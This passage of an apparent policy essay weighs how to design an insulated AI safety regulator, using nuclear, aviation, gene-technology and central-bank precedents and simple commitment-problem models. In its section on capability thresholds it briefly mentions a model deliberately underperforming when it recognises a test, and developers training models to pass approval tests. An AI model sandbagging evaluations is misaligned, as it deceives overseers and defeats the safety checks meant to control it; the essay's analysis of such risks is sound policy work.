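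The two agencies are still separate, but politicians have restored some of the old double duty. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. According to an NRC staff paper, the new statement had to specify that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The old statement, quoted in World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. In the version approved in January 2025, the commission protects the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025). Christopher Hanson, the commissioner whom President Trump fired in June 2025, noted in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that Congress had not changed the agency's independence or authority.

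He was right about the text. A mission statement has little force, and a commissioner could have ignored the word "enabling" without breaking any licensing rule. In its May 2025 executive order, the White House (2025) went further and told the commission to consider nuclear power's benefits to economic and national security, as well as safety, when it licenses reactors. This can change a decision, because a design that is slightly too risky on safety grounds may pass once officials add the value of the electricity.

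The order's defenders are right, though, that somebody has to weigh safety against its cost, since eliminating all risk would mean having no reactors. If the regulator isn't allowed to do this, the legislature has to do it beforehand by setting how much risk is acceptable.

Congress made a smaller change in aviation. From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both promote and police civil flying. After ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Everglades in May 1996, critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to reconsider the dual role. That October, Congress removed the language about "promoting" aviation and added more about safety, as Lunken, a former FAA inspector, explains in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* The law that made the change, the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization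 Act of 1996*, created no new safety agency, and the same staff went on dealing with the same airlines. In 2013, the contents list printed with *section 40101* of the US Code still included a section on the "Promotion of civil aeronautics." Congress would have done much the same if it had only wanted to look responsive after an accident, and it is hard to say how much difference the new wording made or whether the old wording had contributed to the crash.

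Australia has tried the strictest kind of narrow mandate, which limits what the regulator may consider. Under the Gene Technology Act 2000, which aims to protect people's health and safety and the environment, an independent official decides whether anyone may grow or otherwise use a genetically modified organism. An independent panel that reviewed the law in 2005 and 2006 heard from many people who wanted the regulator to consider economic and trade effects too. Its report, online as the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Statutory Review of the Gene Technology Act 2000* (2022), sets out both sides. Groups opposed to modified crops feared that contamination would damage Australia's "clean, green" image abroad and lower the prices its farmers could get. Industry and researchers answered that world markets change too quickly for a one-time assessment to settle whether a crop should be legal.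 The panel asked supporters of a trade test how the regulator would use it to assess an actual application, and none could give a workable example.

The panel also refused to let the regulator weigh benefits, and people on both sides of the debate supported this. Opponents of the crops worried that presumed benefits would outweigh real risks, while some supporters worried that weighing benefits would make the risk assessment look less scientific. Weighing benefits was also difficult in practice, since people were still finding new benefits of insect-resistant cotton years after its release.

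Australian policy still addresses trade, but through the states. Since 2003, a principle issued by the ministers who oversee the scheme has let states designate areas for modified or unmodified crops in order to protect their marketing. A company can therefore have a national license and still be unable to plant in a particular state. An official reply published in Right to Know's *Disclosure of Criteria For Successful Application in Australia* refers questions about trade criteria to the states. In *CropLife submission Gene Technology Amendment Regulation 2* (2026), the industry group CropLife Australia calls trade a "core and unavoidable" concern for its members, yet accepts that it lies outside the Act. An official review, summarized in the National Gene Technology Scheme's *The third review*, concluded that the scheme was working well overall.

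The same exclusion has critics in New Zealand. A Cabinet paper argued that including trade would move the system towards "a balancing of interests" and away from managing risk scientifically. The campaign group Sustainability NZ replied that balancing interests is what democratic governments are for. That is true, but the safety regulator doesn't have to do the balancing. Australia could leave trade out because the states had the legal means to deal with it. An AI agency that ignored competition with China, or the medical value of a new model, would need some other body to take responsibility for them.

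### Whether AI safety can serve as the objective

A central bank with an inflation target has a clear goal, and its critics can judge it against the inflation figure that the statistics office publishes every month. "Frontier AI safety" has no such figure, which may matter a great deal for independence, according to a recent argument about banking.

Most central banks look after financial stability as well as inflation. In *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University in April 2026, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey argued that the stability task is harder to shield from politics. Governments delegate it for the same basic reason as inflation control. They want a safe financial system but are tempted to relax the rules when they want more lending. Yet Bailey calls the delegation "a less robust contract." Success in financial stability, he says, "comes when nothing happens."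 No single number measures stability, and the line between acceptable risk and danger is hard to fix.

Bailey then explains how this leads to political pressure. Interest rates affect everyone in a general way, but rules on bank capital affect particular banks, and those banks lobby. The pressure is most direct when the central bank tells a single firm to do something it wouldn't have chosen. Other government departments also want a say because their own interests are at stake. Lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when a regulator ought to be building up defenses. When Bailey once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky on people's habit of forgetting crises, a listener politely suggested that he stop citing Minsky.

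In a September speech, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), Bailey added that critics attack financial regulation from opposite directions. Some think the central bank is too close to finance, while others, in the industry itself, think it regulates too much. A central bank with an inflation target can at least point to its results. Bailey runs one of the institutions he wants to protect and is in the middle of a dispute about bank capital, so one should expect him to favor more insulation. His account is still persuasive because it explains why the same institution, under the same governor, meets more resistance to its regulation than to its monetary policy.

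Frontier AI safety resembles financial stability in nearly all of these respects and is worse off in some. An AI agency would spend most of its time telling a handful of very large companies what they may do with particular products. Banking crises are also common enough to study, while no AI catastrophe on the scale that legislators worry about has happened yet. Bailey proposes tying financial stability to something more definite, the assurance that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another, though he admits that this may not cover everything. People have suggested three possible anchors for AI safety.

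The most natural safety threshold is a probability of catastrophe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that a reactor design show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this figure because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how the failures combine. There is no established method for AI, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, and experts and professional forecasters disagree enormously about the probability.

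A regulator can't learn the probability of catastrophe from experience. If each release carried a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of n releases without one would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below one in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe. The estimate would therefore have to come from a theory of how models fail, and two competent officials could choose different theories and reach opposite decisions. If a legislature wrote "one in 10,000" into law, the standard would appear fixed, but whoever made the estimate would still decide whether a release met it.

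A capability threshold is easier to check. The law would list capabilities that are banned or that require extra safeguards, and the agency would test models for them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests testing whether a model could guide an amateur through the whole process of making and using a biological weapon. The US government already uses this kind of threshold to designate frontier models, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities.

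The threshold is hard to define exactly. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025, Anthropic had not yet defined the capabilities that would put a model in its next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. The AI company xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. A capable model may also underperform on purpose if it can tell it is being tested. Even when a model does its best, a test measures only what it can do, not how dangerous it is once the developer has added safeguards. A pure capability threshold would have treated Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, because only their safeguards and customers differed. Finally, once approval depends on a test, developers have a reason to train their models to pass it, just as the teacher in South Carolina had a reason to hand out the answers.

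The remaining candidate is a threshold of harm, measured in deaths and dollars. California's 2025 law on frontier models defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These numbers are clear enough for a court to apply. But an agency can count deaths only after they happen, so before a release it still has to judge how likely they are, and that probability is still missing. People will also argue about cause, because a hacker who used a model might have succeeded without it.

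Harm thresholds are better for defining what an agency should leave alone. Under California's definition, for example, a chatbot's political bias would fall outside the agency's mandate. Officials can use capability tests to decide which models to examine closely. Together, the thresholds and tests could give an agency a fairly clear boundary, which most regulators lack. But they would not give the public a simple way to judge whether the agency has done its job, as the monthly inflation figure does for a central bank.

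### Leaving strategy to politicians

If safety is too loose an objective, a legislature could try to narrow it further. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts for a US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Congress would give the board binding authority to decide whether the project may train a much larger model and what research it may use a new model for. As far as possible, the board would judge only technical safety. It could halt the work, but politicians and diplomats would decide what to say to China during the halt. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this limit partly because a board that controlled both the most powerful technology and its strategic use would itself be dangerous.

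She concedes in a footnote that there is no clear line. Fear of falling behind a rival could raise the board's tolerance for risk without anyone intending it. Suppose the government wants to use a model to forecast foreign crises. Whether that is wise depends partly on a technical question, whether the model makes things up, but also on two nontechnical ones: whether a forecast of war might help cause a war, and how an adversary would react to the forecasting.

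The line between technical and strategic decisions also blurs over who sets the acceptable level of risk, which a legislature could address. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set that level as well as judge whether a model meets it. But setting it means deciding how much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead of a rival, which is a strategic decision. Bailey explains that the Bank of England has only operational independence, meaning that the government sets the inflation target and the bank decides how to meet it. Similarly, politicians could set the acceptable level of risk for AI, and the board would apply it to each model. Experts would still have a great deal of influence because the risk is so hard to estimate, but they would no longer decide how much risk the country should accept as if that were a technical question.

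Her board would also have an easier job than one that regulated private developers, because it would have the same access to data centers and information as the contractors working there, and no company's share price would depend on its vote.

### Measuring without deciding

A more drastic way to narrow the body is to take away its power to decide. Freedman would insulate measurement and leave elected institutions to decide how safe is safe enough and what to do when a system falls short. Part of the appeal is that many people could use the same findings. If one administration ignored an alarming result, a state could still act on it if Congress allowed it. A body that only measures would also have a better chance of keeping removal protection after Slaughter.

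Hastings-Woodhouse bases her case for separating facts from decisions on a 1983 report by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, that dealt mostly with hazardous chemicals. The council wanted a clear distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, because managing it involves value judgments that can distort the assessment. It did not recommend separate staffs, for fear that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and would create a team that only estimates risk, because she considers the stakes and the geopolitical pressure so high. Her worry about pressure seems justified, because an official who has already promised a launch will be tempted to find that the model is safe.

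Measurement also involves choices. Someone has to decide which dangers to test for, how many days to spend trying to break a safeguard, and how close to a threshold a result must come to count as a warning. These choices are narrower than the decision to block a model, and other laboratories can repeat the tests, so the arrangement removes much of the politics, though not all of it.

A reader's comment on Freedman's article raises a more serious objection, citing the June directive and asking why an administration that had already overridden Anthropic's own assessment would respect a measurement it dislikes. Freedman answers that a measuring body earns credibility over time. But this takes years, and the government acted within a day.

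Congress has used a stronger arrangement for nuclear weapons plants. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse describes, can't order the Department of Energy to do anything, but the department must let the board into the plants and respond to its recommendations, even those it rejects. A similar duty for AI would not have stopped Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from sending his letter, but he would have had to explain how the letter fitted the measurements.

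### Mandate drift

All of this assumes that a narrow mandate stays narrow. In 2024 Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that it would not. His argument covered any regulator of AI models, and his example was the Frontier Model Division, an office proposed in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed.

Ball assumes that AI will threaten the income of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers over ten or twenty years, and that regulators respond to political pressure from such groups. He then imagines working at the new office. If AI does cause terrible attacks, the FBI and other agencies will take over much of the work. Otherwise, the office has little to do but must still justify its budget. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with the same general-purpose models that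 the office oversees, public schools lose students, and the teachers' unions want action.

Legislators could ask the office for help with education, over which it has no authority. The office could then re-examine the developer's safety paperwork, decide that it falls short of the "reasonable" assurance against hazards that SB 1047 required, and send a stern letter, perhaps followed by a subpoena and a lawsuit. Grateful legislators might reward the office with more staff and wider powers. The bill would also have let the office change, at will, how much computing brought a modified model under its control.

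The best reply to Ball comes from a reader who shares his fears. A scandal involving AI will happen sooner or later, and an existing agency will bend somewhat in response. If no agency exists, politicians will pass a new law in a panic, and it will probably be broader and worse, with all the same bad incentives. On this view, a small agency now is a kind of insurance against a large one later. That is a guess about politics, as Ball's story is, but it corrects a weakness in his argument, which compares a regulator under pressure with a world in which the same pressure leads to no government action. In the June directive, for example, officials had no safety agency to turn to and used export controls.

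Other regulators' histories only partly support Ball. Australia's gene regulator has stayed out of trade questions for 25 years, although organized groups pressed for it to include them. The NRC's mandate did widen, but Congress and the president pushed for the change, not idle staff looking for work, and it favored the industry. Neither case closely matches AI, because a modified crop matters mainly to farming and food, while a general-purpose model can disrupt almost any industry, so far more people would ask an AI agency for favors.

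Much of Ball's story also depends on loose drafting. His imaginary official extends his reach into education through the word "reasonable" and a threshold that the office can change on its own. A statute that listed the harms and fixed the threshold would give a developer good grounds to fight the subpoena in court. A later legislature could widen the list, but only by a public vote. The president's May 2025 order to the NRC is the more worrying precedent because it required no vote.

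## Does insulation make safety standards stricter?

Legislators who shield a safety agency from their own influence usually expect it to be stricter than they would be. The theory behind that expectation comes from economists who studied inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. It is a good theory, but it depends on several premises, and frontier AI satisfies only some of them. After an accident, an insulated agency might well be more lenient than Congress.

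### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when it is best to make a promise but tempting to break it later. *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (Kovner, 2026) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the sirens.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that governments can have the same problem even when they are neither short-sighted nor corrupt. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. A government can announce that it will never build levees, but nobody will believe it, so people build houses and army engineers then build the levees.

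The mathematics needs only two periods. Write g₁ and g₂ for the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ for what private people do, and S for the welfare of society, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so their first decision, x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂), depends on the policy they expect later. Their second, x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂), depends on everything before it. When the second period arrives, the government takes x₁ as given and chooses g₂ so that

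∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂g₂ = 0

The best plan, seen from the start, has an extra term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂g₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

This term represents the effect of expected levees on house building. By the second period the houses are already built, so a government choosing the best policy from that point on ignores the term.

Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if governments allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions. Governments do honor patents, so ordinary law can sometimes solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this work, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* extends the idea to bank regulation, which is closer to AI safety than inflation is.

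Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how large the temptation is. In each period their policymaker bears a cost

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the damage inflation does. The second is the benefit of surprising people, for example through lower unemployment. A policymaker who takes expectations as given chooses π = b/a. But people can do this calculation too, so they expect b/a, nobody is surprised, and the country pays b²/2a for inflation that buys nothing. A binding rule of zero inflation would cost nothing. The trouble is that if people believed in the rule, the policymaker could gain b²/2a by breaking it.

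Reputation can replace a binding rule to some extent. Suppose people respond to a broken promise by expecting high inflation for one period. This punishment is as large as the gain from cheating, but it comes later and so counts for less, which means it can't hold inflation at zero. If q is the value today of one unit of benefit next period, the lowest inflation that reputation can sustain is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times b/a, the rate without any commitment. That is about 5 percent of b/a when q is 0.9 and a third when q is 0.5. Politicians who may lose their seats next year have a low q, so reputation restrains them less.

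None of this was a proposal for an independent central bank. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said in an April 2026 speech that the main papers people now cite for independence had a different purpose. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) made the first concrete institutional proposal, which was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

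Suppose society's loss is the squared shortfall in employment plus χ times the squared deviation of inflation from its best level. The banker gives inflation a larger weight, χ + ε. Rogoff proved that the best ε is greater than zero but finite. A banker who shares society's weights already responds to shocks in the best way, so a small increase in ε barely worsens that response but immediately lowers expected inflation. With a very large ε, expected inflation is already close to zero, so raising ε further gains very little, and when an oil shock hits, the banker lets employment collapse to keep prices steady. Debelle and Fischer similarly warned in 1994 that economists had not shown that more independence is always better.

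### The argument applied to AI

Before a model exists, legislators favor a strict safety standard because they want its developer to build in precautions. Once the model is finished, customers want it, investors have paid for it, and rejecting it can no longer change how the developer trained it, so legislators approve it. The next developer sees this and doesn't spend money on precautions.

A made-up example shows when a tougher body would help. Releasing a model is worth 10 to society. Without precautions, it causes expected harm of 6, and precautions that cost 2 would remove that harm. Legislators who face a finished, unprotected model approve it, because releasing it yields 10 − 6 = 4 and blocking it yields 0. The developer knows this and skips the precautions, so society gets 4.

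If the decision instead goes to a body that counts harm double, the body computes 10 − 12 = −2 and would refuse the unprotected model. The developer again foresees this, so it pays for the precautions and gets approval, and the body never has to refuse anything. Society gets 10 − 2 = 8.

For some models, however, no adequate precaution may exist. The body blocks those, and society loses the 4 it would have had under the legislators. If such models make up a share p of the total, the outcomes are:

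| Who decides | Precautions exist | No precautions exist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Body that counts harm double | 8 | 0 | 8(1 − p) |

The body does better when 8(1 − p) is greater than 4, which means when p is below one half.

The example depends on these assumptions:

- Everyone knows and agrees on the numbers, which are the same for every model, and cares only about the average outcome.
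- Legislators want what is best for society.
- The developer earns more than 2 from a release, pays for the precautions and bears none of the harm. Its training costs don't matter.
- The developer knows beforehand who will decide and how.
- The decision is a plain yes or no. The developer can't add precautions afterwards.
- The body can check whether the precautions are there.
- Nobody overrules the body.
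- No other company, at home or abroad, releases a similar model.

The commitment problem arises only if the developer can't add the precautions for 2 after finishing the model. If it could, legislators would tell it to do so, since they prefer 8 to 4. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Legislators can wait to require safeguards of that kind. The problem is more serious for precautions that a company has to take during training, such as keeping dangerous biology out of the data, because repeating the training may cost more than the harm it would prevent.

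The case for the body also depends on the size of the expected harm. If it exceeds 10, legislators refuse the unprotected model on their own, so Rogoff's delegate isn't needed. If it is below 5, even the body that counts harm double approves. The two therefore disagree only about models with expected harm between 5 and 10, which are worse than they need to be but still better than nothing. Within that range, the case for the body grows with the harm. If the harm is 9, society gains only 1 under the legislators, and the body does better as long as p is below seven eighths.

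Rogoff's warning about fanatics also applies to safety agencies. Suppose the precautions leave an expected harm of 1. The protected model is then worth 7 to society, and an agency that counts harm double still approves it, but one that counts harm eleven times refuses it. An agency required to ignore benefits altogether is the extreme case, which is another reason for the legislature to set the acceptable level of risk itself.

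The legislature could do better than any weight on harm by telling the body to require every precaution that exists and to leave decisions about models that have none to legislators. Society would then get 8 from the models with a precaution and 4 from those without. The nuclear industry's rule of keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" works somewhat like this. But the body would have difficulty finding out which precautions exist, because the developer knows best and would save money by claiming that there are none.

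### Toughness and protection from pressure

In the example, the body's independence alone doesn't change the decision. An official with a 14-year term who weighed benefits and harms as society does would compute 10 − 6 for the finished model and approve it, just as the legislators did. The decision changes because the official gives extra weight to harm, and insulation keeps legislators from dismissing the official for doing so.

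Many people who want an independent AI agency have a simpler worry, that politicians will give in to lobbying or think only of the next election. Kovner describes central banks partly in these terms. Suppose a model's expected benefit is 10 and its expected harm is 12, but legislators add 3 to the benefit because the developer has promised a data center in an important district. They count a net gain of 1 and approve a model that leaves society worse off by 2. An official with ordinary priorities would need only protection from pressure to refuse it.

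A legislature worried about lobbying can appoint competent people and leave them alone, but one worried about its own sensible-looking decisions has to find people who are stricter about safety than it is. That is harder because candidates can pretend to be strict, and the politicians who choose them may prefer someone agreeable.

Central banks haven't relied much on finding such people. González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, finds few institutions that fit Rogoff's model, apart from the Bundesbank before 1998. Most countries instead wrote price stability into law and made their central banks more independent and transparent. New Zealand used a kind of contract under which the governor could lose the job if inflation missed the target. Neither solution transfers easily to AI, because no monthly figure would show that an AI regulator had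 become lenient.

### After an accident

So far, the legislators have been the lenient side, but politicians can become very strict after a disaster, or when they fear one, and specialists may then argue for moderation. In June 2026, a cabinet secretary took Fable 5 off the market, while an outside security expert who had seen the evidence thought the response was excessive. An insulated agency might have left the model available.

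Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has observed that lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes. This suggests a cycle in which politicians are too harsh for a while and then too lax. An agency they can't easily reach would be steadier. Stephenson (2008) makes a general argument of this kind in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*. He judges outcomes by voters' wishes and assumes that agencies know no more than politicians and care less about voters, but he still finds that a majority of voters is better off with some insulation. Presidents may match the typical voter on average, but each one is usually too far to one side, and a slow-moving agency restrains presidents on either side.

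A simple version for safety standards uses a scale from 0 (no precautions) to 10 (no releases). The typical voter wants 5, and presidents alternate between 2 and 8. If each president sets the standard alone, it is always 3 points from what the voter wants. Now suppose the standard ends up halfway between the president's position and that of an agency that always wants 6. It then alternates between 4 and 7, which is 1 or 2 points from what the voter wants.

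The average standard in this case rises from 5 to 5.5, but only because the agency wants 6. If it wanted 4, the standard would alternate between 3 and 6, and the average would fall to 4.5. Either way, insulation makes the standard steadier. It makes the standard stricter only when the agency is stricter than the politicians it replaces, so the effect on any single decision depends on who is in office and how long ago the last accident was.

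Stephenson also argues that less insulation is better when politicians follow voters closely, when the agency has a strong bias of its own, or when the public needs sudden and dramatic changes in policy. The last condition is a real concern for AI, because a standard written in January may not fit the models released in June. An agency that resists politicians may also be slow to respond when they are right.

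### Whether delegation only moves the problem

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, the economist Bennett McCallum (1995) argued that much of the case for delegation rested on a confusion. He first denied that a central bank without a binding rule has to give in to the temptation to inflate. It can keep money growth low on average and still respond to booms and slumps, because the two are independent. Similarly, a legislature could keep refusing to allow unprotected models until developers believed it would not give in.

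Barro and Gordon's model suggests that this could partly work, since the same few developers keep submitting new AI models and would soon notice a pattern. But legislators in the example lose 4 immediately with each refusal, and the benefit may come after they have left office. A single exception for a popular model would also be enough to ruin the record.

McCallum's other, more damaging objection is that if nothing can bind a government, nothing can bind a government and its central bank together. A contract between the two only moves the temptation, because the government must now decide whether to honor the contract. If the agency refuses an unprotected model, legislators would gain 4 by overruling the agency. Delegation therefore helps only if the delay, embarrassment or lost votes from overruling the agency would outweigh that gain. If developers expect the gain to be larger, they will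 skip the precautions as before.

Commitment is therefore a matter of degree, which McCallum's objection tends to obscure. A government could abolish patents too, but it would need a new law and would probably face lawsuits, which reassures inventors enough to keep inventing. A safety agency can offer similar reassurance if changing its decisions requires a statute and a public vote.

In the United States, Trump v. Slaughter removed much of that protection. A president who dislikes a refusal can now replace the agency's head without an act of Congress. McCallum's objection is therefore much stronger against an American AI agency than against the Federal Reserve.

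### Rivals abroad

A central bank with a floating currency can keep prices fairly stable at home while neighboring countries have inflation, but an AI safety agency may not be able to shield its country in the same way. Suppose a foreign company will release a similar model without precautions whatever the agency does, and the harm of 6 comes from such a model existing anywhere, as it might if the model helped people design biological weapons. Refusing the domestic model would then give up a benefit of 10 and prevent no harm, and requiring precautions would waste 2. Even an agency that counted harm double would have no reason to refuse a domestic model that lacked precautions, because the harm would be the same either way.

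Other dangers depend on each company's own product. If people use a domestic model to commit fraud, blocking it prevents some of that fraud, even though a rival's model may enable more. The agency could also apply its standard to foreign models sold in its country, but it couldn't effectively enforce the standard on a model whose weights anyone can download.

In practice the two cases will be hard to tell apart, and the developer will always say its rivals are about to release the same thing. Legislators can also use this claim as a respectable reason to overrule a refusal. Foreign competition therefore makes a strict standard less useful and harder to keep, and an agency can do little about either problem without an international agreement.

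### Binding developers to one another

Developers can have a commitment problem among themselves too. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The generalist brings the product's safety to a level β₀, the specialist raises it to β₁, and they share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, their profits are

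Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of providing it.

If r and both costs are 1 and revenue is split evenly, then without regulation the generalist takes safety to 0.25, the specialist takes it to 0.5, and each earns about 0.19. Suppose a regulator then requires a final level of 0.49, just below what the product already reaches, but only from the specialist. The generalist stops spending on safety, because the specialist must now reach 0.49 in any case. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist earns almost nothing, and safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue in this version of the game, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire in this way.

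Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, which is more than either earns without regulation. The companies could agree to these levels privately, but once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping below 1, and the generalist would foresee this. A legal standard makes the specialist's promise believable, so companies in this position might ask for regulation.

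The result supports placing a firm standard on frontier developers as well as on the companies that build on their models. It supports an independent agency only indirectly. In the model, the regulator announces the standard at the start and always enforces it, so the regulator's own commitment problem never arises. If the companies expected a waiver, the benefit would disappear. In the model, revenue also rises with safety, which is plausible for a medical product whose buyers want it to be reliable but less plausible for protection against a catastrophe, most of whose victims would never have bought anything from either company.

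### Why legislators delegate

Legislators may create an independent body for reasons that have little to do with keeping promises. González-Páramo says independent central banks spread partly because politicians liked constraining their opponents and having someone to blame in a crisis.

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini ask which tasks a country should delegate to officials. Like Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, they assume that officials work for the sake of their reputation. They assume that a politician wants to do just well enough to win the next election. Voters and employers see only results, which depend on talent, effort and luck. When people are very unsure how talented a policymaker is, they learn a lot from good results, so an official works harder. A politician works less hard, because the election then depends more on talent, which effort can't change.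 They therefore favor officials for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or for which nobody knows who is able.

AI safety fits that description well. But it is also hard to measure, and in the model poor measurement makes both kinds of policymaker work less, without favoring either. Alesina and Tabellini's companion paper adds that officials do better where commitment problems are serious or special interests have a lot at stake, and that politicians do better where policy has to be flexible or compensate the losers. Frontier AI has powerful special interests but also changes quickly, so these criteria don't settle who should decide.

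Politicians choose which tasks to delegate, and they don't have to choose what is best for the country. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, conclude that politicians delegate risky tasks so that somebody else takes the blame, an idea they trace to the political scientist Morris Fiorina. Politicians keep the tasks that let them reward supporters or attract large campaign contributions. AI safety is both risky and of great interest to rich companies. Legislators could create an agency that takes the blame for accidents while they keep enough influence over it to help a donor. Such an agency would look independent, but developers would have little reason to fear its refusals.

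The political scientist Terry Moe gave a bleaker account in a 1989 essay, summarized in Wikisum's *Moe*. In his view, interest groups largely determine how Congress designs an agency. The winning groups know they may lose power later, so they protect their victory by writing detailed rules into the statute, staffing the agency with professionals and limiting political oversight, even if this makes the agency clumsy. The losing side usually has enough votes to demand concessions, and it asks for appeals, delays, formal assessments and ways for politicians to interfere. One of Moe's examples is OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Labor unions burdened it with awkward provisions meant to force it to act, and business groups got its structure fragmented.

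An AI safety agency would probably emerge from a similar bargain between people who fear the technology and companies that sell it. If Congress wrote the law soon after a disaster, the first group would have more influence, and insulation would preserve a strict standard after the public lost interest. But insulation would also preserve a weak standard written in a calm year with the industry's help, making it harder for a later majority to tighten it.

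## What the record of central banks and safety regulators shows

No country has an insulated agency that decides whether developers may release frontier models, so the evidence has to come from older fields. Most of it concerns central banks, because nearly every country has one and publishes an inflation rate. Safety regulators are a closer match for AI, but researchers have rarely managed to separate the effect of insulation from that of other differences between agencies.

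### Central banks and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen OECD countries and found that inflation tended to be higher and less steady where politicians controlled the central bank. Countries with independent banks didn't seem to have slower growth or more unemployment as a result. This was better than Rogoff's theory predicted, since his strict central banker keeps prices steady but does some harm to employment. But sixteen countries is a small sample, and a correlation across them can't show what would happen to a country that changed its law.

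Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence went with low inflation in advanced economies but not in developing ones, as Bundesbank president Nagel recounts in his April 2026 speech. In developing countries, they found the link only when they measured independence by how often central bank governors lost their jobs. Even that measure is ambiguous, because a government may fire a governor for letting inflation rise.

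Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies in a meta-regression, which treats each study's result as one data point and tests what explains the differences. They found clear publication bias, meaning that the published studies overrepresent certain results, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation. A second paper of theirs from the same year, which Nagel cites in a footnote, let the effect differ by country and found it significant in only a minority of more than 100 countries. Of two later papers, one found the effect only in developing economies and the other only in advanced ones.

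A much larger study by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and tries to establish cause. A country may reform its central bank when it is already getting inflation under control, which makes the reform look more effective than it was. To avoid this, they use only the part of each reform that peer pressure within the region can explain. Ten years after a reform, money supply growth in excess of economic growth was about 21 percent lower. Credibility, measured by how close inflation came to the announced target, was almost 15 percent higher.

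The method assumes that reforms elsewhere in the region affect a country's money growth only through that country's own reform. This is doubtful, because neighbors trade with one another and often take up the same economic ideas at the same time. The size of the effect is also hard to take literally, though its direction is more believable. Jung and colleagues attribute the 21 percent drop to a rise of one percentage point in the independence index, which is a tiny change on a scale from 0 to 1.

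The effects were significant in democracies but not in autocracies or in countries with fixed exchange rates. They were weak or absent where the central bank had an inflation target, perhaps because most of those banks were already very independent. The index fell at some point in 76 countries, and by a lot in 15 of them, but the harm from these reversals was harder to prove because few were large.

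### Whether independence deserves the credit

Adam Posen, an economist then at the New York Fed, argued in the mid-1990s that central bank independence and low inflation may have a common cause. Banks and investors usually dislike inflation, and where they are powerful, politicians give the central bank independence and tolerate high interest rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly says independence may be only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one. If so, a country that copied the statute without similar support for low inflation would gain little.

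Japan is the standard counterexample to the link between legal independence and stable prices. Until the 1990s its central bank had one of the lowest scores for legal independence in the world, yet prices were stable. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* concludes that legal independence predicts very little, but it also describes the Bank of Japan as far freer in practice than its low score implied. Independence in practice may still matter, then, but the case casts doubt on the scores that most studies rely on.

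Researchers haven't found a good measure of central banks' actual independence. In Jung and colleagues' data, the turnover of governors had no significant relationship with money growth or credibility, although the 1992 result had depended on that measure. Governors leave for many reasons, and a government can keep a compliant one for decades. Nagel cites a recent study in which Ioannidou and co-authors argue that although legal independence has risen since 1980, appointments of governors have become more political, and that this has made inflation worse.

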